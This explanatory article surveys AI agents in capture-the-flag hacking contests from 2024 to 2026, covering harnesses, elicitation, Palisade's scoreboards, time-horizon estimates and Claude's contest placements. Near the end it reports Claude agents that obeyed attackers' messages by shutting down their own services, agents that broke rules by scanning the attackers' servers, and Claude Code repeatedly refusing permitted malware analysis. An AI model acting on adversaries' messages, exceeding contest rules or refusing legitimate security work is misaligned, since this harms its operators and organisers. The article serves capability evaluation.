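# Open Hacking Competitions Between AI Agents and Human Teams: What the Placements Show

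## What is a capture-the-flag contest, and how does an AI agent enter one?

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which teams break into systems that the organisers made vulnerable on purpose. Each challenge hides a flag, a short secret string that teams submit for points to prove they found the weakness. The first well-known CTF took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Universities, companies and armed forces now use CTFs for training and recruitment, and many people play them for sport. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others began to enter, sometimes on the same scoreboard as human teams, and some of them finished ahead of most of the humans. How much such a finish shows depends heavily on the contest's format and how the system took part.

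### Formats and scoring

Most CTFs use the jeopardy format, in which every team gets the same fixed list of separate challenges, each worth points, and can solve them in any order. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran one on a university campus, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), that gave teams 24 hours to solve 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on difficulty. Organisers commonly break ties by ranking the faster team higher, which favours software. Some contests reward speed more directly. At AI Village's *HalCTF*, an agents-only contest at DEF CON in 2026, certain challenges lost value as more teams solved them.

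Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, sort the challenges into roughly the categories most organisers use. Cryptography challenges involve weak or misused encryption. In reverse engineering, the player has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Binary exploitation (players call it "pwn") means hijacking a program through errors in how it handles memory. Web challenges involve exploiting a website to get protected data, and forensics means recovering evidence from files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic. Contests range in difficulty from picoCTF, which is for school pupils, to DEF CON's own, which attracts the best professional teams in the world.

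In an attack-defence contest, teams attack each other's machines while defending their own. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents through a two-team version in *Cybersecurity AI*, using Hack The Box, a commercial hacking-practice platform. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags from the other machine and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. In one match, a team captured a flag worth 100 points, lost 100 for downtime on its own machine, and tied with an opponent that had captured no flags.

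### How an agent solves a challenge

A language model by itself only produces text. To compete, it needs software that gives it the challenge, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This software is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold, and a model together with its harness is called an agent.

In an invented cryptography challenge, the download holds vault.bin, which contains 25 bytes of gibberish, and lock.py, the short program that produced them. The harness gives the model the task description and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to list the files, then one to print lock.py. The program uses XOR to combine each byte of the secret with one character of a four-character password, going back to the first character after every fourth byte. Applying XOR again with the same password restores the secret.

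The agent needs the password. It guesses that the password is a four-digit number and writes a script that tries all 10,000, but none produces readable text. Under the contest rules, every flag begins with "CTF{", so the agent XORs those four characters with the first four encrypted bytes and gets the password, "moss". It writes another script, which decrypts the file to "CTF{old_keys_gather_moss}", and submits that string. If the scoring system had rejected it, the agent would have kept trying until it found a valid flag or used up its allowance of steps, time or money.

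Wrong guesses like the first one are normal. According to *InterCode* (2023), the paper behind a popular set of practice challenges for agents, neither humans nor agents can usually solve a CTF challenge in a single attempt. The harness can be very simple. The one used in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) had two functions, one for running commands and one for submitting flags. But the details of a harness can determine whether an agent succeeds. The same model would have failed if the harness had cut off lock.py after the first few lines or stopped the agent after three steps.

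An agent usually involves two parties, a developer and an entrant. The developer trained the model, as Anthropic trained Claude and OpenAI trained GPT. The entrant, often a separate start-up, research group or lone enthusiast, built the agent and signed it up. One developer's model can therefore appear on a scoreboard several times, under different team names and with different results. An entrant can also run the same harness with different models. Tang and colleagues ran one proprietary security agent with several versions of Claude on their 17 challenges. It scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5, enough for second place among the human teams, and 1,100 with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

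### How much the humans help

In some contests nobody can help an agent once it has started. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge between fully automatic systems, and teams could not interact with them after deployment, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic software repair. Anthropic chose a similarly hands-off approach for a contest in March 2025. Its researcher, who was moving into a new apartment, started Claude 32 minutes late and went back to carrying boxes while it solved challenges.

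At the other extreme, a person pastes the challenge into a chat window, runs the suggested commands by hand and pastes back the output. This is one kind of human-in-the-loop entry, and it was the slowest of the methods Anthropic used during picoCTF. Claude progressed far faster with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

CSAW's *LLM CTF Attack Competition*, a student event for AI-assisted hacking, accepts chat-guided entries, autonomous ones and hybrids of the two, as long as the solution comes from the AI system. Xi and colleagues, who help to run it, define an autonomous entry as one in which people may start, stop or watch the agent but do not intervene while it is solving. Not all entrants use this definition. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, described an agent as autonomous. 0ca solved no challenges by hand but encouraged the agent to try new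 approaches whenever it gave up, which makes the entry a hybrid by Xi and colleagues' definition.

A human in the loop may also contribute very little. Players in Tang and colleagues' contest rejected fewer than 1% of the commands their AI assistant suggested, and typically returned the output within half a minute. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought such players acted as little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

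Organizers can't tell any of this from a flag alone, so CSAW requires complete logs. In its 2025 contest, teams that guided a model by chat solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges, teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and teams with hybrids solved 7.7. I would not rely on those averages, because only two teams ran autonomous agents and three ran hybrids, and their members may have been more skilled.

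### Why evaluators turned to live contests

Before 2025, most of the evidence on AI hacking came from benchmarks, fixed collections of challenges that a developer or research group runs on its own computers. Many of those challenges are old and have solutions online, so a model's training data may have included them. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Some of the nine were probably just easy, so the result is weak evidence of memorization, but memorization is hard to rule out in any public test. One remedy is to use unpublished challenges, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which tested Google's Gemini on 50 of them.

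A live contest also offers new challenges, and human teams attempt them at the same time, so an agent's score can be compared with theirs. The contest runs for a fixed time, and Anthropic, which entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, noted that a few days is enough time to adjust prompts but not to improve the model. In some of those competitions, Claude had to defend a network against human attackers who could adapt to its strategy. In a jeopardy contest, human teams compete with the agent for rank but don't attack it, and the challenges don't change.

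In-house tests had given scores that were far too low, which gave evaluators another reason to look outside their own laboratories. The two standard examples are from 2024 and involve models that are now obsolete.

The first is CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. The best published scores were 5% on buffer overflows (inputs too long for the memory that a program sets aside) and 24% on a harder category, advanced memory corruption. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking. But the test gave a model an entire source file and required a single answer without written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, built a harness named Naptime with a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, and gave the model up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. The scores rose to 100%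 on buffer overflows and 76% on advanced memory corruption.

The second is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges taken from picoCTF. The original researchers solved 40% with GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% after a few weeks of fairly ordinary work. They gave the agent more tools, more steps, and a longer memory of earlier output, and instructed it to reason before each action. Using only GPT-4o, they reached 92%.

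The often-quoted gains of "5% to 100%" and "40% to 92%" slightly overstate the effect of changing the harness. GPT-4o did not produce the 40%, and the later results allowed repeated attempts while the published ones did not. In the next table, the last two columns use the same model and both allow repeated attempts.

| Test and model | Published score | Simple set-up, repeated attempts | Better harness, repeated attempts |
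|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 16% (best model 24%) | 42% | 76% |
| The same after removal of a shortcut | none | 32% | 55% |
| InterCode-CTF, 85 solvable tasks, GPT-4o | none (GPT-4: 40% of 100 tasks) | 50% | 92% |

The shortcut was accidental. Many of the test programs crashed on any unusual character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. Even in the least favorable row, the better harness adds 23 percentage points. On InterCode-CTF, it solved far more than the simple set-up did, despite having five attempts instead of ten.

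Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, including the choice of tools, instructions, and number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability score published without those details as a fact about one testing configuration, which seems right to me for both of the 2024 cases.

Models have since improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of cyber tasks a leading model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Tests still underestimate models, though. In March 2026, AISI found that larger computing budgets substantially raised success on its private cyber tasks, most of all for newer models, and its later tests with large budgets suggested the same in other fields. *How Inference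 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound, partly because its experiments used a single simple harness.

### Crowdsourced elicitation

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, propose that more teams try to find out what a model can do, because one team's assumptions could hide half of its abilities. In crowdsourced elicitation, evaluators offer a prize, let anyone enter an agent, and take the best result as evidence of what current models can do. Petrov and Volkov tried this at two Hack The Box events in March 2025, with $7,500 in bounties. Part of their argument is that an AI track needs only modest extra funding, because organisers already hold hundreds of CTFs a year and write the challenges for them.

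I find the argument convincing for raising the lower bound on what agents can do. One unaided success shows that an agent can do the task. If every entrant fails, we learn only that none of them could do it, and who enters depends on incentives. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited signed up. A criminal group with a good harness would have even less reason to reveal it for a share of $7,500.

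Organisers have used three designs. The first puts agents and human teams in one ranking. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes a 48-hour jeopardy contest of this kind, and Anthropic's entries in ordinary human competitions fit the same design. The second uses separate scoreboards for the same challenges. NeuroGrid, which also ran on Hack The Box, took this approach, giving human-only teams and AI-agent teams the same 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The third admits only machines. HalCTF is a recent example, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, as the largest contest so far for autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. A rank in a machine-only contest compares an agent only with other agents.

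## How did AI agents do in the two Palisade Research events of March 2025?

Palisade's two events took place a week apart, and AI agents shared a scoreboard with human teams in both. In the first, AI vs. Humans, most agents solved every challenge except one. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had twenty times as many teams and a wider range of challenges, and the best agent solved about a third of them. Palisade then used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate how long a task an agent could complete, measured by the time the task takes humans.

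### AI vs. Humans

AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours, from 14 to 16 March 2025, and Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. Hack The Box supplied 20 challenges, all in cryptography or reverse engineering, which teams could download and work on offline. Petrov and Volkov, who organised the event for Palisade, wanted to make entry as easy as possible for AI teams, and an agent is easier to build if it doesn't have to interact with a remote machine.

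Petrov and Volkov also tried to set the difficulty in advance. They ran React&Plan, an agent Palisade already had from Turtayev and colleagues' work on InterCode-CTF, on older tasks in the style of Hack The Box, and aimed for a level at which it would solve about half. In the contest it solved 14 of 20 tasks, and five of the other six agents solved 18 or 19. Palisade had somewhat underestimated the agent it knew best and badly underestimated most of the others. This repeated the mistake made in the 2024 tests, even though Palisade was well aware of those tests.

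| Agent | Entrant | Challenges solved (of 20) | Rank, human teams included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a Spanish start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | a frontier lab | 19 | 30 |
| imperturbable | an individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | an individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

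According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI placed 20th because it was the fastest of everyone who solved 19. Only speed separated 20th place from 33rd, and no agent could have placed higher than 20th without solving the last challenge. The contest therefore can't show which of the four leading agents was the best hacker, since all four had run out of challenges they could solve.

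The challenges ran out quickly, and Palisade's charts of the contest cover little more than the first two of the 48 hours. The AI news site The Decoder reports in *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* that the median lines for the three best agents and the ten best human teams rise almost together. Petrov and Volkov were impressed that the humans could keep up and asked them how. The players credited their long experience as professional CTF competitors, which had made the standard techniques familiar.

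Anthropic's Claude, which started 32 minutes late, was about as fast. After adjusting for the delay, Anthropic found that Claude and the fastest human team stayed level for roughly the first 17 minutes. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes what is almost certainly the same run, in which Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, which a human team can match only by adding people. Many of the top human teams had five members, according to Hack The Box, but the team that came second had two.

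### Who entered

Palisade invited 14 AI teams, and two accepted. It most wanted start-ups that sell offensive AI tools, because it thought they would like to advertise an agent that beats some percentage of humans. It invited nine, but most never replied and none took part. It also invited three groups of researchers who had published on hacking agents, one of which entered Cyagent, and two frontier labs, one of which entered FCT. The other outside entrants, Alias Robotics (with CAI) and three individuals, joined without an invitation.

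Petrov and Volkov suggest that the missing start-ups either sell to particular customers, who don't need public proof, or get their credibility elsewhere, such as from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The second suggestion has some support, since Axios reported in August 2025 that an agent from Xbow, a Seattle start-up, had just reached the top of the worldwide ranking on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. For a company selling security tests, that is arguably a better advertisement than beating other teams in a hacking competition.

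The prize money was probably not much of an attraction, since CAI won $750 as the best AI team with a harness that had taken about 500 hours to build. But its makers used the result much as Palisade had predicted. *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)*, a paper on CAI's 2025 contests by Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, all of Alias Robotics, includes it under the heading "Five CTF Dominations". The paper is useful because nobody else has published the details of CAI's runs, but it is a vendor's account of its own product.

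### Seven agents or eight

The published accounts of AI vs. Humans disagree about how many agents took part. They also differ slightly on the size of the field and CAI's final rank.

| Account | AI entrants | Entrants on 19 of 20 | Size of field | CAI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | 7 agents from 6 teams | 4 | 158 active teams | 20 |
| Hack The Box | 8 teams | 5 | 150 active human teams | 20 |
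| Anthropic | 8 teams | not given | 161 teams | not given |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | not given | not given | 163 teams | 21 |

Most of the disagreement about the agents disappears if Palisade's table omits one of them. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 challenges and came 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams. In Palisade's table, 30th place belongs to FCT, the frontier lab's entry, so FCT is almost certainly Claude. But only two agents rank above FCT in that table, which would make Claude third. For Claude to have come fourth, another agent must have finished between 22nd and 29th, where every team solved 19 challenges. Adding that agent brings the total to eight, five of which solved 19 challenges, as Hack The Box reported.

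Palisade's recruitment figures also suggest there was an eighth agent. Three individuals signed up, but Petrov and Volkov name the agents of only two. The third would bring the total to six outside entrants plus Palisade's own two agents. This is an inference, because neither Palisade's paper nor Hack The Box's article explains the difference. The unnamed agent might have broken a rule, or its owner might have asked Palisade to leave it out.

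The two organisers may well have worked from the same list of teams. Petrov and Volkov divide the 158 active teams into 152 human teams and 6 AI teams. Hack The Box's 150 human teams and 8 AI teams also add up to 158, which suggests that it counted as AI two entries that Petrov and Volkov counted as human. The match could also be a coincidence if 150 is a round number. Hack The Box also writes that the agents faced 403 human teams, but 403 teams registered in total, and well over half of them never solved anything. The totals of 161 and 163 remain unexplained.

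None of this changes the result much. On either count, a little over half of the agents missed only one challenge.

### The challenge no agent solved

Hack The Box does not name the challenge that no agent solved, but it suggests two possible reasons for the failure. Some necessary information may have existed only in memory while the program was running, so a player had to run the program and copy its memory at the right moment. Or the challenge's author may have heavily obfuscated the code, scrambling it to make it hard to read. A player might then have had to collect bytes from several parts of the file, put them in the right order and run the result.

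Hack The Box supports the first guess by stating that AI coding agents read code as text and do not run it, which is wrong for this contest. Palisade entered an ordinary copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the person behind imperturbable also used Claude Code. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer, so it can write a script, run it and read the output. It would be surprising if any agent had solved 19 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges without running code.

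Anthropic's description of its entry is less decisive. Before the contest, its staff gave Claude tools for reading the challenge files and submitting flags, but Anthropic mentions no tool for running code. The Kali Linux machine, which would have let Claude run code, comes from Anthropic's account of picoCTF, a different contest. The description of this entry is compatible with Hack The Box's guess if read literally, but it is probably just incomplete. Axios reports that Anthropic's researcher used only Claude.ai and Claude Code in the contests he entered after picoCTF, and Anthropic says that this entry was more than a chat on Claude.ai. The entry therefore presumably used Claude Code, although neither source says so directly.

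A narrower version of the guess could still be right. An agent that can run its own scripts may be unable to run the program it is studying, for instance because the program needs Windows and the agent works in Linux, or it may use a debugger badly. Later in the same article, however, Hack The Box abandons both of its guesses, blames the format of the data and recommends that agents learn to read images. It also says the agents had no trouble with web exploitation, which the contest did not include.

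The challenge was very hard. Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the human teams solved it, the lowest rate for any of the 20. But the scoreboard suggests that difficulty only partly explains why the agents missed it. Cyagent, in 34th place, had 18 solves, so the 14 entries ranked 20th to 33rd must all have had 19. If five of those were agents, nine were human teams. Adding the 19 teams that solved everything gives 28 human teams with at least 19 solves. About two thirds of those teams solved all 20 challenges, but none of the five agents did.

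If each of those five agents had had the same two-in-three chance of solving the challenge as a human team of similar strength, the chance of all five failing would have been less than 1%. That figure is too low because it assumes the agents failed independently, and at least three of them probably ran on Claude and would have shared its weaknesses. Still, the challenge seems to have been harder for the agents of early 2025 than for human teams of similar overall strength, though the published evidence isn't enough to say why.

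### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse is an annual Hack The Box contest. In 2025 it ran from 21 to 26 March, with 62 challenges in 11 categories. The 8,129 registered teams had 18,369 players, and 3,994 of the teams solved at least one challenge. Palisade invited the AI teams from the previous week to join, but only Alias Robotics did. Palisade entered three agents of its own, including one based on Aider, another programming tool.

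| Agent | Challenges solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

Petrov and Volkov blame Palisade's poor scores on their harness, which they had not designed to interact with remote machines. About two thirds of the challenges required that. The harness can't be the whole explanation, though, because around 20 of the challenges did not need a remote machine, and Palisade's best agent solved 5. A week earlier, the same agent had solved 19 out of 20 offline challenges. The offline challenges in Cyber Apocalypse must have been harder or less suited to the agents, or else Palisade put less effort into them. The published scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

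Palisade did much better later in the year with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that it came 25th in one of the hardest contests of 2025, one place behind the team then ranked third in the world.

CAI finished in 859th place, but it played for only three hours. Alias Robotics says CAI was in 22nd place when the company switched it off. Another 837 teams overtook it over the following days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the contest lasted 72 hours, while Palisade's dates suggest about five days. Either way, CAI played for less than 5% of the available time.

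Neither rank is a good measure of what CAI could do. Three hours into a contest that lasts for days, the ranking mostly reflects who solved the easier challenges fastest, and some strong human teams may not have started. The final rank compares three hours of CAI's work with several days of everyone else's. If CAI had continued, it would presumably have finished between the two ranks, but its early pace doesn't reliably predict where. In a contest on industrial systems later that year, CAI ran for 24 hours but stopped scoring after about 20 hours.

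Alias Robotics had also stopped CAI after three hours in AI vs. Humans, but this affected its placement much less than in Cyber Apocalypse. CAI was sixth when it stopped and finished 20th or 21st. It had already solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so hardly any team could overtake it without solving all 20, whereas in Cyber Apocalypse it had left 42 challenges unsolved.

Petrov and Volkov report that CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it captured 30 of 77 flags. Both figures describe the same result. There were more flags than challenges because some challenges had several. A hypothetical challenge about investigating an infected laptop might award one flag for finding the malicious file and another for identifying the server it contacted.

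One of the company's claims depends on whether results are counted in flags or in challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare CAI's 19 flags in AI vs. Humans with its 30 flags in Cyber Apocalypse, both in three hours, and present the increase as a sign of rapidly growing capability. Counted in challenges, the increase is from 19 to 20. Even that comparison shows little about capability, because the first contest had only 20 challenges and the second had different ones.

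### How Palisade got from solves to one hour

The agents failed most of the challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, so Palisade could look in the results for the point at which they began to fail. It used the 50% time horizon, a measure that METR, a research non-profit, had developed for software engineering. The horizon is the time humans take on tasks at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Petrov and Volkov put it at about one hour for the agents in Cyber Apocalypse, close to what METR had found for programming tasks.

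The first step is to work out how long each challenge takes a human. Hack The Box records when each participant first opens a challenge, by downloading its files or starting the machine it runs on, and when that participant submits the flag. The human time for the challenge is the median time between the two across participants.

The second step is to mark each challenge as solved or unsolved by AI and fit a curve to the marks. METR's method uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, and plots human time on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 minutes to 20 counts for as much as going from 10 hours to 20. One way to write the curve is

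p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a challenge, p(t) is the chance that the AI solves it, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply the chance falls as challenges get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever the value of k. The fitted values of h and k are those that make the observed solves and failures most probable.

The following example is invented. An agent attempts six challenges, each of which takes humans twice as long as the one before.

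| Human time | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | 80 min | 160 min | 320 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's result | solved | solved | failed | solved | failed | failed |
| Chance on the fitted curve | 95% | 86% | 65% | 35% | 14% | 5% |

The best fit has k at about 1.75 and h at about 57 minutes, which is midway between 40 and 80 on a logarithmic scale. The agent did not attempt any challenge of that length, but its failure at 40 minutes and its success at 80 roughly balance each other. On the same curve, the agent has an 80% chance of solving a challenge of about 26 minutes, less than half its 50% horizon.

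In Palisade's chart of the real data, as The Decoder describes it, human times range from 5 minutes to 40 hours, and the agents' success curve crosses 50% at 1.3 hours. Petrov and Volkov round this to about an hour and write that agents can "reliably" solve challenges of this length, but "reliably" is too strong a word for a 50% success rate.

### What the hour depends on

The result depends on which humans are timed. Cyber Apocalypse was open to everybody, from beginners to professionals, and a challenge that takes a professional half an hour could take a beginner all day. If the humans in the invented example had all taken twice as long, the same agent's horizon would have been 113 minutes instead of 57.

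Petrov and Volkov's abstract refers to the effort of a median CTF participant, but the human times in the chart behind the one-hour estimate come from the top 1% of human teams, so "median" probably means the median within that group. Solving challenges that take some of the best teams an hour is more impressive than solving ones that take an average player an hour. Petrov and Volkov also repeated the estimate with larger and smaller groups of top teams and found that it kept a similar order of magnitude. This supports the estimate, but the horizon could still be several times longer or shorter.

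The way Hack The Box measures time is a bigger problem, because the clock keeps running while a team sleeps, eats or works on something else. A team that downloads every challenge at the start and reaches the last one on the third day would have a time of more than 48 hours for it, even if the solution took 20 minutes. Some of the recorded times must include time away from the challenge, since nobody works on a puzzle for 40 hours without a break. This makes challenges look longer than they were and so lengthens the horizon.

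Other features of the data probably shorten the estimated time horizon. Only teams that found the flag have a recorded time, so the times for hard challenges come from the stronger or luckier teams and leave out those that gave up after two days. The best agent stopped after three hours, and the other three couldn't work on most of the challenges, so some of the failures in the chart are challenges that no agent seriously attempted. If CAI had run for the full event, the curve would probably have crossed 50% further to the right.

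These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models, less than a tenth of Palisade's 78 minutes. The models he tested in mid-2025 were no worse than those in the March contests, but he used experts' estimates of how long the tasks should take, which exclude time spent asleep. He also gave each model only one attempt, while entrants at the Palisade events could improve their agents and let them try again. He later listed the single attempt as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

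Palisade's one-hour figure is best treated as a rough estimate for these agents in this contest. It does show that the agents could sometimes solve challenges that took good human teams more than a few minutes, but the list of solved challenges shows this without a fitted curve.

### Estimates from 2026

Later studies took more care over the human times and estimated considerably longer horizons. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Each model had a budget of two million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. When Lyptus raised the budget to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1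 to 10.5 hours.

Lyptus also found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, Palisade's 78 minutes would have grown to about five and a half hours in a year, which is between the two figures for GPT-5.3 Codex. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two studies measured human time very differently.

AISI measures horizons at a stricter standard, 80% reliability, so they are shorter for the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its human data is therefore better than a contest scoreboard could provide, though it has only a few timings for its longest tasks.

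By May 2026 this test was almost too easy for the newest models. The institute had six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, the longest taking 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth as well once the institute removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Palisade could not have calculated one from AI vs. Humans for the same reason.

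The institute has since built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest one so far, which has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

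## How much does an agent's rank depend on the contest it enters?

CAI's 20th and 859th places are hard to compare because Alias Robotics switched it off early both times. Claude's results are easier to compare. Anthropic entered it in seven competitions between February and June 2025, and its results ranged from the top 3% of the field to no solved challenges.

| Contest | Dates in 2025 | Format | Challenges solved | Rank |
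|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier | 8 February | network defence | not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | jeopardy | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March | jeopardy | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Western Regional CCDC, regional | from 28 March | network defence | not applicable | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | from 4 April | jeopardy | 0 | not given |
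| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | jeopardy | 0 | not given |
| Airbnb (by invitation) | 24–26 June | jeopardy | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Differences between versions of Claude probably explain little of this range. Anthropic does not name the version it used in each contest, but Axios reports that Sonnet 3.7 was the company's most advanced available model during the spring contests. Sonnet 3.7 came out in late February and its successors in May, so Anthropic very probably used the same model in all five contests in March and April. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans in mid-March and none at PlaidCTF less than three weeks later.

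The main difference was difficulty. PlaidCTF attracts strong teams, and the DEF CON qualifier decides who plays in DEF CON's own contest. After PlaidCTF, Anthropic did not expect Claude to do well in the qualifier either. But a score of zero is as poor a measure of an agent's exact ability as a near-perfect score, since Claude might have been one step from solving several challenges or made no progress on any. The picoCTF and Airbnb results are more informative, because Claude solved many challenges in each and failed many others.

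Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, and Anthropic points out that about 70% of the teams didn't either. But many teams sign up for a CTF and then hardly play. Even at the much easier AI vs. Humans, well over half of the registered teams solved nothing. Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF, so if the 70% includes teams that never tried, Claude did worse than the comparison suggests.

Team size also varies between contests, so the same rank can represent different results. Airbnb allowed at most five people per team. For DEF CON's 2026 qualifier, several Brazilian clubs combined into a team of roughly 73 participants, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

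### Defending a network

The two other entries were in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams keep a network running while hackers working for the organisers attack it. Unlike in an attack-defence contest, the teams do not attack each other. They earn points for keeping services online and must also complete business tasks the organisers hand out during the event.

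Claude came 10th of 28 in the eight-hour qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional, which lasted 16 hours over two days. It probably played better in the regional, but the other eight teams there had all qualified, and it placed lower relative to the field. Before the qualifier, Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given it an outdated version of its tool for running commands. For the regional, they gave it a better one and assigned different agents to separate jobs, such as securing machines and responding to incidents.

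Both ranks somewhat overstate how well Claude did against the human teams. In the qualifier, the attackers were less aggressive toward Claude than toward the human teams. In the regional, the students had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude didn't, because Anthropic could not reproduce the students' exact set-up. Anthropic discloses both advantages but doesn't estimate how many places Claude gained from them.

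These contests also exposed failures that a human team would be unlikely to have. One server in the regional played an aquarium animation made of text characters whenever anyone logged in. A person would have ignored it, but it immediately filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text Claude can process at once. When the window was full, the harness had Claude write a summary and passed it to a new copy of Claude. The summary described the fish but left out the attempt to log in, and Claude never got into that server.

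The same method of summarising worked well in most other situations, and Claude could not have played for 16 hours without it. But in the qualifier, after a long series of summaries, Claude stopped working and drifted into what Anthropic calls quasi-philosophical rumination, for reasons Anthropic still does not entirely understand.

Claude returned to the regional in March 2026, when two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which came fifth of nine. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by qweary (2026), a member of the attacking team, gives the fullest account. Claude's team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Qweary believes it answered more of the business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. It again had no camera to defend, and no thermal printer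 or industrial control panel.

The move from sixth to fifth in a year doesn't show how much Claude improved, because the opposition had changed too much. Anthropic had given each student team $100 of Claude credit, and some of the attackers were using Claude as well.

The attackers also found they could talk to Claude's team. It had printed them a boastful letter, and they replied by suggesting that it look more closely at some of its own services and files. Soon afterwards, another attacker took down its router. When the router came back, the agents began shutting down their own services to remove suspected intrusions. qweary attributes the shutdowns to the message, which is plausible but hard to confirm from the attackers' side, and a nervous human team might also have overreacted. The agents also broke the rules by scanning the attackers' own servers, and the organisers had to intervene.

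Some agents also refuse certain tasks. Alias Robotics compared CAI with Claude Code on challenges from a contest about industrial systems. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to analyse malware even though they had explained that the work was for a competition. They were promoting a rival product, but qweary also met refusals while attacking the student networks. One Claude session refused every instruction, and qweary had to start a new one. An agent that refuses to analyse malware would rank lower in a contest full of malware than in one full of cryptography, even if it were equally capable at both.

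### Fast starts and plateaus

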